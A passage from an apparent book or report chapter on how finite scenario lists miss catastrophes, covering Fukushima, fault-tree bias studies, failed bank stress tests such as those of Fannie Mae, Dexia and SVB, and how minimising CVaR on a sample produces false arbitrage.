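A plant designed to survive the largest accident on the list may still fail in a smaller one. Nuclear regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, assuming that a plant able to handle those could handle smaller leaks. In 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and coolant slowly escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

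### The Fukushima tsunami

The Fukushima Daiichi disaster in Japan is a clear case of a catastrophe that people raised as a possibility and then set aside. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several estimates of the highest tsunami the plant might face. Heights are in metres above the local sea-level reference, and the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres.

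| Year | Source of the figure | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original design, from a tsunami that reached a nearby port in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a major earthquake off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Update using the 2002 method | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Actual flood level around reactors 1 to 4 | about 14–15 m |

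The 2008 calculation was based on a credible warning from a government earthquake research body. In 2002 the body had said that a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, the undersea fault zone off the country's north-east coast. It estimated the chance at about 20% over thirty years for the trench as a whole. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima, but one had struck further north in 1896. TEPCO's engineers moved that earthquake south in their model and got a wave that would flood the site.

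In July 2008 TEPCO's managers decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further, and they built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The water flooded generators and electrical equipment in the basements, so reactors 1 to 4 lost all alternating-current power, and the fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. Japanese safety guidelines had also excluded a long loss of this power from the scenarios designers had to consider, on the assumption that someone would repair the power lines or the backup generators would work.

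The official inquiries agreed that human failings contributed to the Fukushima disaster. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, chairman of the Japanese parliament's commission, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" in the commission's 2012 report. The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. A separate government committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, concluded that planners should prepare for events with extreme consequences even when they think them very unlikely. In his 2015 report on the accident, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency pointed to a widespread belief in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were too safe for such an accident.

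Some later court rulings were more lenient toward those responsible. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court decided that the state did not owe compensation. The real earthquake was far larger than the one in the 2008 calculation, and most of the judges thought that a sea wall based on that calculation would probably not have kept the water out. Listing a hazard does not necessarily protect against it. But the dissenting judge argued that watertight buildings could have protected the equipment, and these would have depended much less on predicting the wave accurately.

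The owner of the Onagawa plant, on the same coast, had made a different choice and built it almost 15 metres above the sea. The plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake, but it shut down safely.

### How well people notice what is missing

TEPCO had the missing scenario in its files, but in other cases the assessors have only a list and a sense of how complete it is. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios is useful only if someone can sensibly estimate their likelihood, and psychologists have tested whether people can.

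Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation*, showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches and sub-branches. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Others did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches without telling them.

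If a tree has no branch for the battery, a flat battery belongs under "all other problems". Removing branches should therefore increase the share of "all other problems" by the share those branches had in the full tree.

| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
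| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | *7.8%* | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

With the first shortened tree, the figure for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it did not double. The students gave most of the missing probability to the branches still shown. Asking people to think about how complete the tree was helped somewhat, but not enough. Professional car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches, even though they knew that cars have starting systems.

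The researchers also found that people rated a branch as more important in total when it was split in two. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, showed that this is a general pattern. In one of their studies, students estimated a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. A catch-all row is hardly divided at all, so anyone who fills one in by intuition is likely to make it too small.

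Psychologists still disagree about how much of the fault-tree result is due to forgetfulness. Fischhoff and colleagues thought that people failed to think of causes they weren't shown. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, supported this with a study of hospitality managers, who made the same error about why a restaurant might lose money. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, suggested instead that people stretch the remaining categories to cover the missing causes. Someone who sees no battery branch may not have forgotten flat batteries, but may reasonably count them as faults in the starting system.

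If Hirt and Castellan are right, the table overstates how much probability people lose. But misfiling would still matter in a hazard log, because an engineer who files an unfamiliar failure under a familiar heading will probably also give it the usual severity and remedy for that heading, and so misdescribe the hazard.

The benchmark's "should have been" figures come from students who saw the full tree, so they measure people's consistency rather than their accuracy about cars. Cars are also an easy case because the participants had heard of every missing cause, and nobody can run the same experiment with causes that no one has thought of.

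### Why banks chose mild tests for themselves

Lapses of imagination are only part of the reason catastrophes are left off the lists. In a February 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave three reasons why banks' own stress tests before the crisis had been so mild.

One was disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate a danger more as memories of it fade. Drivers slow down after passing a crash and speed up again a few miles later. Banks had set their tests using data from what Haldane called the golden decade, the calm years from 1998 to 2007. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane pointed out that under a bell curve, a daily loss of just 7.26 standard deviations should happen about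 once in the age of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong.

Haldane also blamed network effects. A bank can examine its own borrowers, but its safety depends on its trading partners, on their trading partners, and so on through a chain it cannot see. When many banks sell the same assets to protect themselves, they push prices down and worsen one another's losses. A bank that tests itself in isolation leaves out these effects, however severe the shocks it assumes.

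Haldane's third reason was poor incentives. Some years before the crisis, British officials held a seminar with banks about their stress tests and asked why the scenarios were so mild. One banker explained that nobody had any reason to show management severe ones. In a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank. The officials were appalled, but Haldane admitted that events had proved the banker right.

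A single anecdote, told in a speech by an official with an interest in shifting blame towards banks, cannot establish how common this thinking was. But the incentive argument, unlike the other two, explains why a bank might leave out a scenario that its staff had already thought of.

Haldane wanted the authorities to set common scenarios and to account for the knock-on effects between banks. The Federal Reserve's test sets common scenarios, which takes the choice away from people whose bonuses depend on it. The test also draws on more than a decade of history, although a rule based on post-war recessions still relies on the past. It does less to account for knock-on effects. The closest it comes is to assume that each bank's largest counterparty defaults, which is a single failure per bank rather than a chain of failures.

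### The case for a short list

People who write these lists can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they can't include everything and that a list is useful only if it leads to a decision. Each extra scenario in the US test would require another nine-quarter projection for every bank. An engineer who had to protect a reactor against every imaginable accident could never finish the design.

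Scenario writers also have to defend their choices. The Federal Reserve's requirements cost banks money, and industry groups sued it in December 2024 for more say in the test. If banks object to a 58% fall in share prices, the Fed can cite the falls of 1973, 2001 and 2007–09. It would be much harder to justify a precise number for a crisis that has never happened. Even Barr, who advocates more variety, wants scenarios to be "severe but plausible", a phrase Schroeder quotes from his 2023 speech. A bank's directors are also unlikely to act on a scenario they think is absurd.

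A short list is also easier to defend when the safeguard is general, like bank capital, than when it protects against one hazard, like a sea wall. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so money that a bank holds against a recession can also cover losses from a fraud or a cyberattack. Even a list with one scenario therefore gives a bank some protection against catastrophes that are not on it, up to the size of the loss the scenario produces.

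The weak part of the reply is the word "plausible", because people judge plausibility largely by what has happened before and what they can easily picture. The commenter who found the 2026 recession implausible wanted the Federal Reserve to pay more attention to historical precedent. TEPCO's 15.7-metre wave had no precedent off Fukushima either. The company's managers were entitled to doubt the estimate, but while experts reviewed it, the plant kept running with defences for a wave of about six metres.

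## What bank stress tests missed

US regulators first tied a capital requirement to a stress test in 2002. Since then, several institutions in the United States and Europe have collapsed soon after passing an official test, so we can compare the scenarios in those tests with what happened.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support the market for home loans, and by mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. Based on the accounts they reported at the time, both met this requirement in all 24 quarters it was in force. In 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. In September 2008,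 the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

OFHEO's list of scenarios included a fall in house prices. As Frame, Gerardi and Willen explain in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the regulator copied the path of prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Prices there rose by about 2% over ten quarters and then fell by 11% from peak to trough. After 2006, prices fell by almost 18% nationally. The first ten quarters without a fall in prices also made the scenario milder, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

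OFHEO's model for predicting defaults from house prices was also wrong. The regulator estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Frame and colleagues ran it with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. For 2007 and 2008, it still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, when the true figure was 2% to 2.5%.

They then reran the stress test on the companies' main product, 30-year fixed-rate loans. The law already required capital worth 0.45% of the loans the companies guaranteed, and the table shows when the test would first have required more than that.

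| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter, with more data on borrowers | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have shown a problem only in the quarter when the companies failed. Either improvement alone would have given less than a year's warning, but the two together would have given two years.

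Even the improved test had a large gap, because OFHEO examined only the loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so tests run before then could not include them. The improved test still implies that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital if it had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues rightly find implausible.

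OFHEO's stress test included a housing crash, but got its size, its timing and the link between prices and defaults wrong. Frame and colleagues do not condemn OFHEO merely because the actual crash was worse than its scenario. No national price index had ever recorded so large a fall, and holding enough capital to survive any conceivable crash might cost more than it is worth. They do criticise the scenario's ten quarters of rising prices, which are much harder to defend in a test of falling prices.

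From 2003 to 2007, the test never required Freddie Mac to hold as much as 2% in capital, while a much cruder rule, a flat legal minimum that used no scenarios, required between 3% and 4.5%.

### The Irish banks in 2010

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published stress test results for 91 banks that held 65% of the EU's banking assets. *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (CEBS, 2010) describes the adverse scenario as a second, mild recession, in which the euro area's economy shrank by 0.2% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011 while government bonds lost value. To pass, a bank had to keep its Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money, above 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion.

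Ireland's two largest banks passed. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that Allied Irish Banks (AIB) ended the scenario at 7.4% and Bank of Ireland at 7.8%, although AIB's figure included €7.4 billion that it had yet to raise. The Irish regulator then added further losses on property loans, and AIB still passed with €352 million to spare.

By November 2010, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland were waiting for rescue money from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, the Mail & Guardian reported. In March 2011 the Central Bank of Ireland ran a harsher test and found that AIB needed €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion. It had a higher pass mark and covered an extra year, so errors in the first test explain only part of the difference.

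The euro area grew by about 2% in 2010 instead of entering the recession in the scenario, but the Irish banks still needed rescuing. Property loans were on the list, but the losses assumed for them were too small. Large depositors and bondholders also took their money out of the banks that autumn. CEBS had knowingly left this danger out, stating in its report that the exercise did not directly test liquidity, which is a bank's ability to find cash when people want their money back.

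CEBS was fairly candid about other weaknesses. It pointed out that the banks' capital included about €170 billion of government support, and it warned against complacency.

### Dexia in 2011

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments, did much better in its test than the Irish banks had in theirs. The 2011 European exercise used a stricter measure, core Tier 1 capital, with a pass mark of 5%. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* explains that the test covered two years and assumed each bank's balance sheet stayed as it was in December 2010. Dexia's ratio fell only from 12.1% to 10.4%, and just eight banks finished higher, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*.

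The results came out in July, and in October governments broke the bank up. Belgium bought the Belgian arm for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining bank's borrowing.

Dexia had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which lenders became unwilling to renew as the Greek debt crisis worsened. The bank also had to hand over cash as security on interest-rate contracts that lost value when long-term rates fell. Its capital ratio of 10.4% was little help with either problem. FIRSTonline also criticised the test for leaving out a default by any euro-area government.

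The European Commission defended the test, arguing that government debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for financial markets, added that the problem was now more one of liquidity than solvency. He was probably right, but this is a weak defence of the test. A stress test is supposed to cover conditions worse than today's. Supervisors knew the danger of Dexia's dependence on short-term borrowing, which had already contributed to a rescue in 2008, but they left that danger out of the published test.

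### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their money, most of it above the limit for deposit insurance. SVB put most of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

In 2022 rates rose quickly. The table compares the two scenarios in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) with what happened.

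| | End of 2021 | Severely adverse scenario | Baseline scenario | Actual, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month government rate | about 0% | stays near 0% | about 1.5% by early 2025 | about 4% |
| 10-year government yield | about 1.5% | drops to 0.75% | about 2.5% by early 2025 | just under 4% |

The severe scenario would have been good for SVB's bonds, and even in the baseline, interest rates rose much less than they actually did. In every severely adverse scenario from 2019 to 2023, the 3-month rate either fell to 0.1% or started there and stayed, according to figures in the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*. The scenarios imitate past recessions, and the Federal Reserve notes that rates have typically fallen in recessions. According to CU Times' *Feds Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), the only tests that departed from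 the usual pattern were those in 2013 and 2015.

The Federal Reserve had considered rising interest rates before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its 2022 market shock included them, but applied only to banks with large trading operations. In February 2023, a month before the failure, the Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023) introduced an exploratory shock with higher inflation. This shock covered only the largest US banks and had no effect on their capital requirements.

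SVB had never taken the supervisory test, and its first was due in 2024, after Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. Under the older rules it would have taken one every year from 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The review argues that the looser rules weakened oversight of the bank. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure, and that public filings were enough to show that SVB was probably insolvent by early March 2023.

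Kupiec has the stronger argument about the supervisory test itself, because SVB would have faced falling or near-zero rates in every test. The older rules would also have required SVB to run tests with its own scenarios, which the Federal Reserve thinks might have helped the bank find its particular weaknesses.

Even a scenario with rising rates might not have exposed SVB's weakness. At the end of 2022, SVB's core capital was $13.7 billion, or 12.1% of risk-weighted assets. The rules let it ignore falls in the market value of bonds it had not sold. Counting those losses for bonds classed as available for sale would have lowered the ratio to 10.4%, which was still comfortable. But SVB had about $15 billion more in losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. These losses exceeded its entire core capital, and the older rules ignored them too. A loss in the scenario therefore has no effect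 on the result if the accounting rules exclude it.

### SVB's own models

SVB also had its own list of scenarios. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the only interest-rate scenario in the limits set by SVB's board was a gradual fall of one percentage point over a year. Managers also tracked a longer-term measure, how much the present value of the bank's assets minus that of its liabilities would drop if rates rose. This measure had exceeded the bank's limits on and off since 2017.

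In April 2022 managers at Silicon Valley Bank brought its measured interest-rate risk back within the bank's limits by assuming that deposits would stay for longer. For example, a hypothetical bank has £100 of bonds that lose 5% of their value when rates rise by one point, and £90 of deposits that it expects to keep for about a year. The rise takes £5 off the value of the bonds and about £0.90 off the present value of the deposits it owes, so the bank is £4.10 worse off. If it instead assumes that depositors will stay for four years, the present value of the deposits falls by about £3.60 and the calculated loss is only £1.40, even though the bonds and depositors are the same.

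According to the Federal Reserve, SVB's new assumption had little support in its data. Between March and July 2022, the bank also removed the hedges that would have protected its income from rising interest rates, because managers had become more worried about rates falling.

SVB treated its liquidity test similarly. At the end of August 2022, the test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of stress. In October, managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the amount required by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish what they intended, but says changing a model is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

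SVB also assumed that many of the withdrawals in a crisis would come only after the first 30 days. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Together that was about 85% of all deposits. The Federal Reserve compares this with Washington Mutual's failure in 2008, when customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days. No bank of SVB's size had ever had such a fast run, so its managers had some excuse for not predicting the speed. They had included a run in their list of scenarios but got its timing wrong, whereas the Federal Reserve had left rising rates out of its main scenario.

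### The 2009 US test

The case for stress tests starts with the one US officials ran on the 19 largest banks in early 2009, during the financial crisis. In its adverse scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. The actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%, so the scenario was about right overall, though too mild for 2009.

In May the Federal Reserve told ten of the banks to find about $75 billion of extra capital between them. Nine found their share without new public money, although Citigroup did so partly by converting the government's existing investment into ordinary shares. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more help from the Treasury. Frame and colleagues report that people widely regarded the exercise as credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. In testimony to Congress, Feldberg (2024) judged that early efforts in other countries were not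 as good as the American one.

Much of that credibility came from outside the scenario, because the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise money privately. Officials could therefore publish bad results without starting a panic. Frame and colleagues call this promise critical to the test's success. The test's effect is also hard to separate from that of the government's other efforts to end the crisis.

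The 2009 stress test is weak evidence on the problem of unlisted catastrophes. Regulators wrote its scenario during the recession it described, so they did not have to anticipate it. They did show that a test can measure the damage from a known disaster and get banks to repair it, which is valuable.

### The pandemic and the channel argument

The 2020 pandemic tested banks against a shock that was missing from the Federal Reserve's stress-test scenario. In that scenario, published in February 2020, unemployment peaked at 10%. The actual rate reached almost 15% in April. No large US bank failed, and the big banks' capital ratios were higher at the end of the year than at the start.

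Supporters of stress testing can cite this as evidence that scenario writers don't need to name the cause of a crisis, since capital absorbs losses from any source. They need only cover the channels through which a bank loses money, such as borrowers defaulting or bonds losing value, and make the losses large enough. In symbols, a bank is safe from an unlisted event e if

loss(e) ≤ loss(s)

for some listed scenario s whose losses its capital can cover.

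Stress tests measure a bank's net loss, so gains in one part of its business can hide a weakness in another. Suppose a bank loses £8 billion on loans in a recession but gains £3 billion on its large bond holding because interest rates fall. Its net loss is £5 billion, and it holds that much capital. The bonds make the bank look safer in this test, but if rates rise instead and it loses £6 billion on them, its capital will not be enough, even if every borrower repays.

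The argument also works only for dangers that capital can absorb. Frightened customers can drain a bank's deposits before it has recorded a loss, as SVB's did. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed in a way that their test covered, so a harsher scenario and a better model could have revealed the problem. But a deeper recession in Dexia's test would have helped little, because the test did not measure whether the bank could keep borrowing.

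The pandemic supports the argument less than it first appears to, because the full losses never occurred. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion in March 2020, with payments to households, extra unemployment benefits and forgivable loans to small firms. Many borrowers could also postpone their mortgage payments. Household incomes rose in 2020. House prices rose by about 10%, whereas the stress scenario assumed a fall of more than a quarter. Unemployment was higher than in the scenario, but public money kept many people who lost their jobs from defaulting on their loans.

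In June 2020 the Federal Reserve tried to estimate what might have happened without the stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits. It ran three pandemic scenarios, with unemployment peaking at between 15.6% and 19.5%. In these scenarios, banks lost between $560 billion and $700 billion on loans, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12% to between 7.7% and 9.5%. The combined ratio stayed well above the minimum, although several banks came close to it.

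These figures suggest that most large banks would have survived with much less public help, which supports the channel argument. However, they come from a model, and no past recession had closed so much of the economy at once. The Federal Reserve was unsure enough that it barred large banks from buying back their shares, capped their dividends and tested them again in December.

### Failures that never happened

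After SVB collapsed, anyone could see that the scenarios had the wrong interest rates. When a bank raises capital after a bad stress test result and then survives, there is no similar evidence that the test helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money. The Federal Reserve reports that the capital ratios of the banks it tests have more than doubled since 2009. Some of those banks have probably avoided failure as a result, but nobody can identify which ones.

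Suppose a supervisor tests 100 banks and ten fail the test. Those ten raise capital and survive, but one of the 90 that passed collapses. The public record doesn't show how many of the ten would have collapsed without the new capital. It could have been six, in which case the test prevented most of the collapses, or none, in which case the test missed the only weak bank.

We can't estimate how often stress tests go wrong from a list of banks that passed and then collapsed, because the list leaves out the banks that passed and survived. Most of the 84 banks that passed in 2010 did not need a rescue that year. But their survival is weak evidence that the tests were right, since the adverse scenario did not occur and a fragile bank can look like a sound one in a mild year.

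A more promising check is to compare a test's smaller predictions with events as they happen. Anyone could compare the default forecasts from OFHEO's model with actual defaults each quarter, without waiting for a crash. Frame and colleagues did this for the years from 2000 onward and found that the forecasts were consistently too low. Until 2006, though, the errors were small, and a regulator who saw them could easily have decided that the model was good enough.

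## How optimising against a finite list creates hidden risk

When a bank uses a list of sampled scenarios to estimate the risk of a portfolio it already holds, the estimate may be too high or too low, depending on which scenarios were sampled. If the bank uses the same list to choose a portfolio, the estimate for the one it chooses tends to be too low, because the portfolios that look safest are often those whose risk the list understates.

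Suppose a bank compares 100 portfolios that all have a true CVaR of 10, and its estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for a portfolio picked in advance is right on average. But the lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 7.5, so if the bank picks that portfolio, it will report a risk of about 7.5 when the true risk is 10.

That bank's risk estimate is wrong, but it loses nothing by its choice of portfolio because all the portfolios are equally risky. The choice does harm when some portfolios are much more exposed than others to an event missing from the list.

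### Two assets and five scenarios

An investor has £100 and can buy two assets, A and B. The list contains five equally likely scenarios. This table shows the return in pounds on £100 of each asset in those five scenarios and in a sixth that nobody has listed.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Asset B | 2 | 0 | −3 | 3 | −1 | +5 |

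The worst 20% of the list is scenario 3 alone, so the 80% CVaR is the loss in that scenario, which is 2 for A and 3 for B.

Now suppose the investor can also sell short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Selling k units of B short (a unit is £100) raises enough money to hold 1 + k units of A. Since A beats B by exactly 1 in every listed scenario, the return there is

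(1 + k)A − kB = A + k(A − B) = A + k

The worst listed return is then k − 2, so CVaR is 2 − k, which falls without limit as k grows.

| Portfolio | 80% CVaR from the list | Loss in the unlisted scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All B | 3 | −5 (a gain) |
| Half in each | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All A | 2 | 10 |
| 3 units of A, 2 of B sold short (k = 2) | 0 | 40 |
| 11 units of A, 10 of B sold short (k = 10) | −8 | 160 |

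Each £1 improvement in CVaR adds £15 to the loss in the unlisted scenario. At k = 10, CVaR is −8, which means the investor makes at least £8 in every listed scenario but would lose £160 in the unlisted one, more than they started with. An optimiser that minimises CVaR would keep raising k beyond 10, because a larger k always lowers CVaR.

Asset A might have beaten B five times by luck, or because of how investors price disaster risk. B pays out in a disaster, like an insurance policy, so investors will accept a lower return from it the rest of the time. A loses heavily in a disaster, so few people would hold it unless it returned more in ordinary times. A list without the disaster therefore includes the extra return for taking the risk but leaves out the losses, and the assets most exposed to the disaster will often look like the best ones.

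### False arbitrage under every coherent measure

An arbitrage is a trade that can make money and cannot lose any. Buying A and selling B short looks like an arbitrage in the listed scenarios, but it is a false arbitrage because it can lose money in scenarios missing from the list. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) showed in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* that no coherent risk measure is immune to this problem.

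Their proof uses all four axioms. Suppose portfolios G and H cost the same, but G returns at least d more than H in every scenario in the sample, where d is greater than zero. Buying G and selling H short then gains at least d in every scenario, so by monotonicity and translation invariance the risk of this trade is at most −d. Now take any portfolio F and add the trade a times over. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity,

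ρ(F + a(G − H)) ≤ ρ(F) + aρ(G − H) ≤ ρ(F) − ad

Increasing a always lowers the risk, so there is no best portfolio. This would be correct if G beat H in every possible state of the world, because the investor could then safely make unlimited money. The mistake is to treat the sample as if it contained every state.

Coherence itself is not the cause, since VaR has the same flaw when a bank calculates it by fitting a bell curve to the data, as Kondor (2014) points out in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*. In his view, the cause is the use of measures based only on the loss side, under which a large enough gain makes risk negative. Variance can't fall below zero, so an optimiser that minimises it doesn't push positions towards infinity in this way.

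How often does pure luck produce a false arbitrage? Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give an exact formula for an investor who minimises the single worst loss in the sample, with N assets and T periods of data. It applies when returns follow a bell curve or another elliptical distribution, a family of similar symmetric shapes. If T is at least N,

chance that a best portfolio exists = [C(T−1, N−1) + C(T−1, N) + … + C(T−1, T−1)] / 2^(T−1)

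where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For two assets and five periods this is 15/16. The remaining 1/16 is easy to check, because it is the chance that one of two equally good assets beats the other five times running, 2 × (1/2)⁵. The formula gives these figures for ten assets:

| Periods of data | Assets per period | Chance of a false arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 79% |
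| 20 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 30 | 0.33 | 1.2% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.015% |

With very large numbers of assets and observations, the change becomes abrupt. A false arbitrage is almost certain if the ratio of assets to observations is above 1/2, and almost impossible if it is below. For CVaR at 95% or 99%, the critical ratio is also very close to 1/2. It is smaller at lower confidence levels, because the average then includes milder outcomes and can more easily be a gain.

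### How much data an optimiser needs

A sample large enough to avoid false arbitrage can still lead to a poor portfolio. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) studied an imaginary market where every asset has independent bell-curve returns with the same average and spread. The best portfolio in that market is known to hold equal amounts of every asset. They calculated how much riskier than this one a portfolio would be if an investor chose it by minimising expected shortfall on a limited sample. The table gives their results at the 97.5% level used in the Basel rules.

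| Excess of true risk over the minimum | Observations per asset | Observations for 100 assets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 25% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 35 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 72 | 7,200 |

Collecting 3,500 daily observations takes 14 years, and collecting 7,200 takes almost 29. A fund that uses monthly data would need nearly 300 years to get within 10%. Few markets stay the same for that long, and many companies don't last that long.

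The investor cannot detect the error from the calculated risk. As the ratio of assets to observations approaches its critical value, the risk calculated from the sample shrinks towards zero while the true risk of the chosen portfolio grows without limit.

An investor who knows that returns follow a bell curve, and has to estimate only its centre and spread, needs 682 observations for 10% accuracy instead of 3,500. The smaller sample is enough because the simulated returns did follow a bell curve. Caccioli and colleagues expect larger errors in real markets, where extreme returns are more common, and their simulations with such returns support this.

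Small portfolios have the same problem. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, repeatedly simulated an investor choosing among ten stocks using 250 days of bell-curve returns, with fresh data each time. At the 95% level, only the worst 12 or 13 days determine the CVaR. Among chosen portfolios with a true average return of 0.1% a day, true CVaR ranged from 1.3% to 4%, so an investor with unlucky data could bear about three times as much risk as one with lucky data for the same average return.

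All these calculations assume that the future comes from the same distribution as the sample. More data will eventually correct a false arbitrage that arose by chance, but not one that arose because the data source cannot produce the disaster.

### When the investor knows the true probabilities

A limit on measured risk can fail to restrain investors even when the list of scenarios is complete. Herdegen and Khan (2021), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, studied investors who know the exact probability of every outcome and can trade any amount without cost. They found that the limit can fail because for any portfolio there may be another with a higher expected return and a lower measured risk. They call this strong ρ-arbitrage.

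Their theorem covers any risk measure that satisfies the coherence axioms other than subadditivity, whether or not it is also subadditive. Unless the measure is as conservative as the worst case, some market has strong ρ-arbitrage but no true arbitrage. So if a measure gives any possible loss less than full weight, someone can construct a trade that exploits this. The theorem does not show that such trades are common in real markets.

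Herdegen and Khan also give an exact test for expected shortfall. The pessimist from the dual form of CVaR must find new probabilities that give every asset the same expected return as cash. Every possible outcome must keep some probability, and the pessimist must multiply each original probability by less than the usual maximum, which is 5 at the 80% level and 100 at the 99% level. The market is free of ρ-arbitrage, including a weaker form in which risk does not rise, if and only if such probabilities exist.

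To apply this to assets A and B, suppose cash earns nothing and the sixth scenario has a true probability u, with the rest shared equally among the other five. Buying A and selling B short gains 1 in each of the first five scenarios and loses 15 in the sixth, so it breaks even on average only if the sixth has a probability of 1/16. At the 80% level the pessimist can multiply u by almost 5, so u has to be more than 1/80, or 1.25%, for the pessimist's probability to reach 1/16.

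If u is 1%, adding the scenario to the list does not stop the optimiser from increasing the bet, because the correct 80% CVaR is then 2.4 − 0.2k, which still falls as the bet grows. If u is 2%, the CVaR is 2.8 + 0.6k, which rises with the bet. At the 99% level, the CVaR rises with the bet if u is just above 1 in 1,600. A higher confidence level therefore helps once the event is on the list, even with a small probability.

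Herdegen and Khan give an example with bell-curve returns that uses the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's expected return above cash divided by its standard deviation. At the Basel level, expected shortfall is about 2.34 standard deviations minus the expected return above cash. If the best available Sharpe ratio is 2.5, measured risk is negative and the limit has no effect. A broad share index has a far lower ratio in a typical year, but a short, calm record can make a strategy appear to reach 2.5, especially if it earns a steady income by insuring others against disasters.

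### Position limits and regularisation

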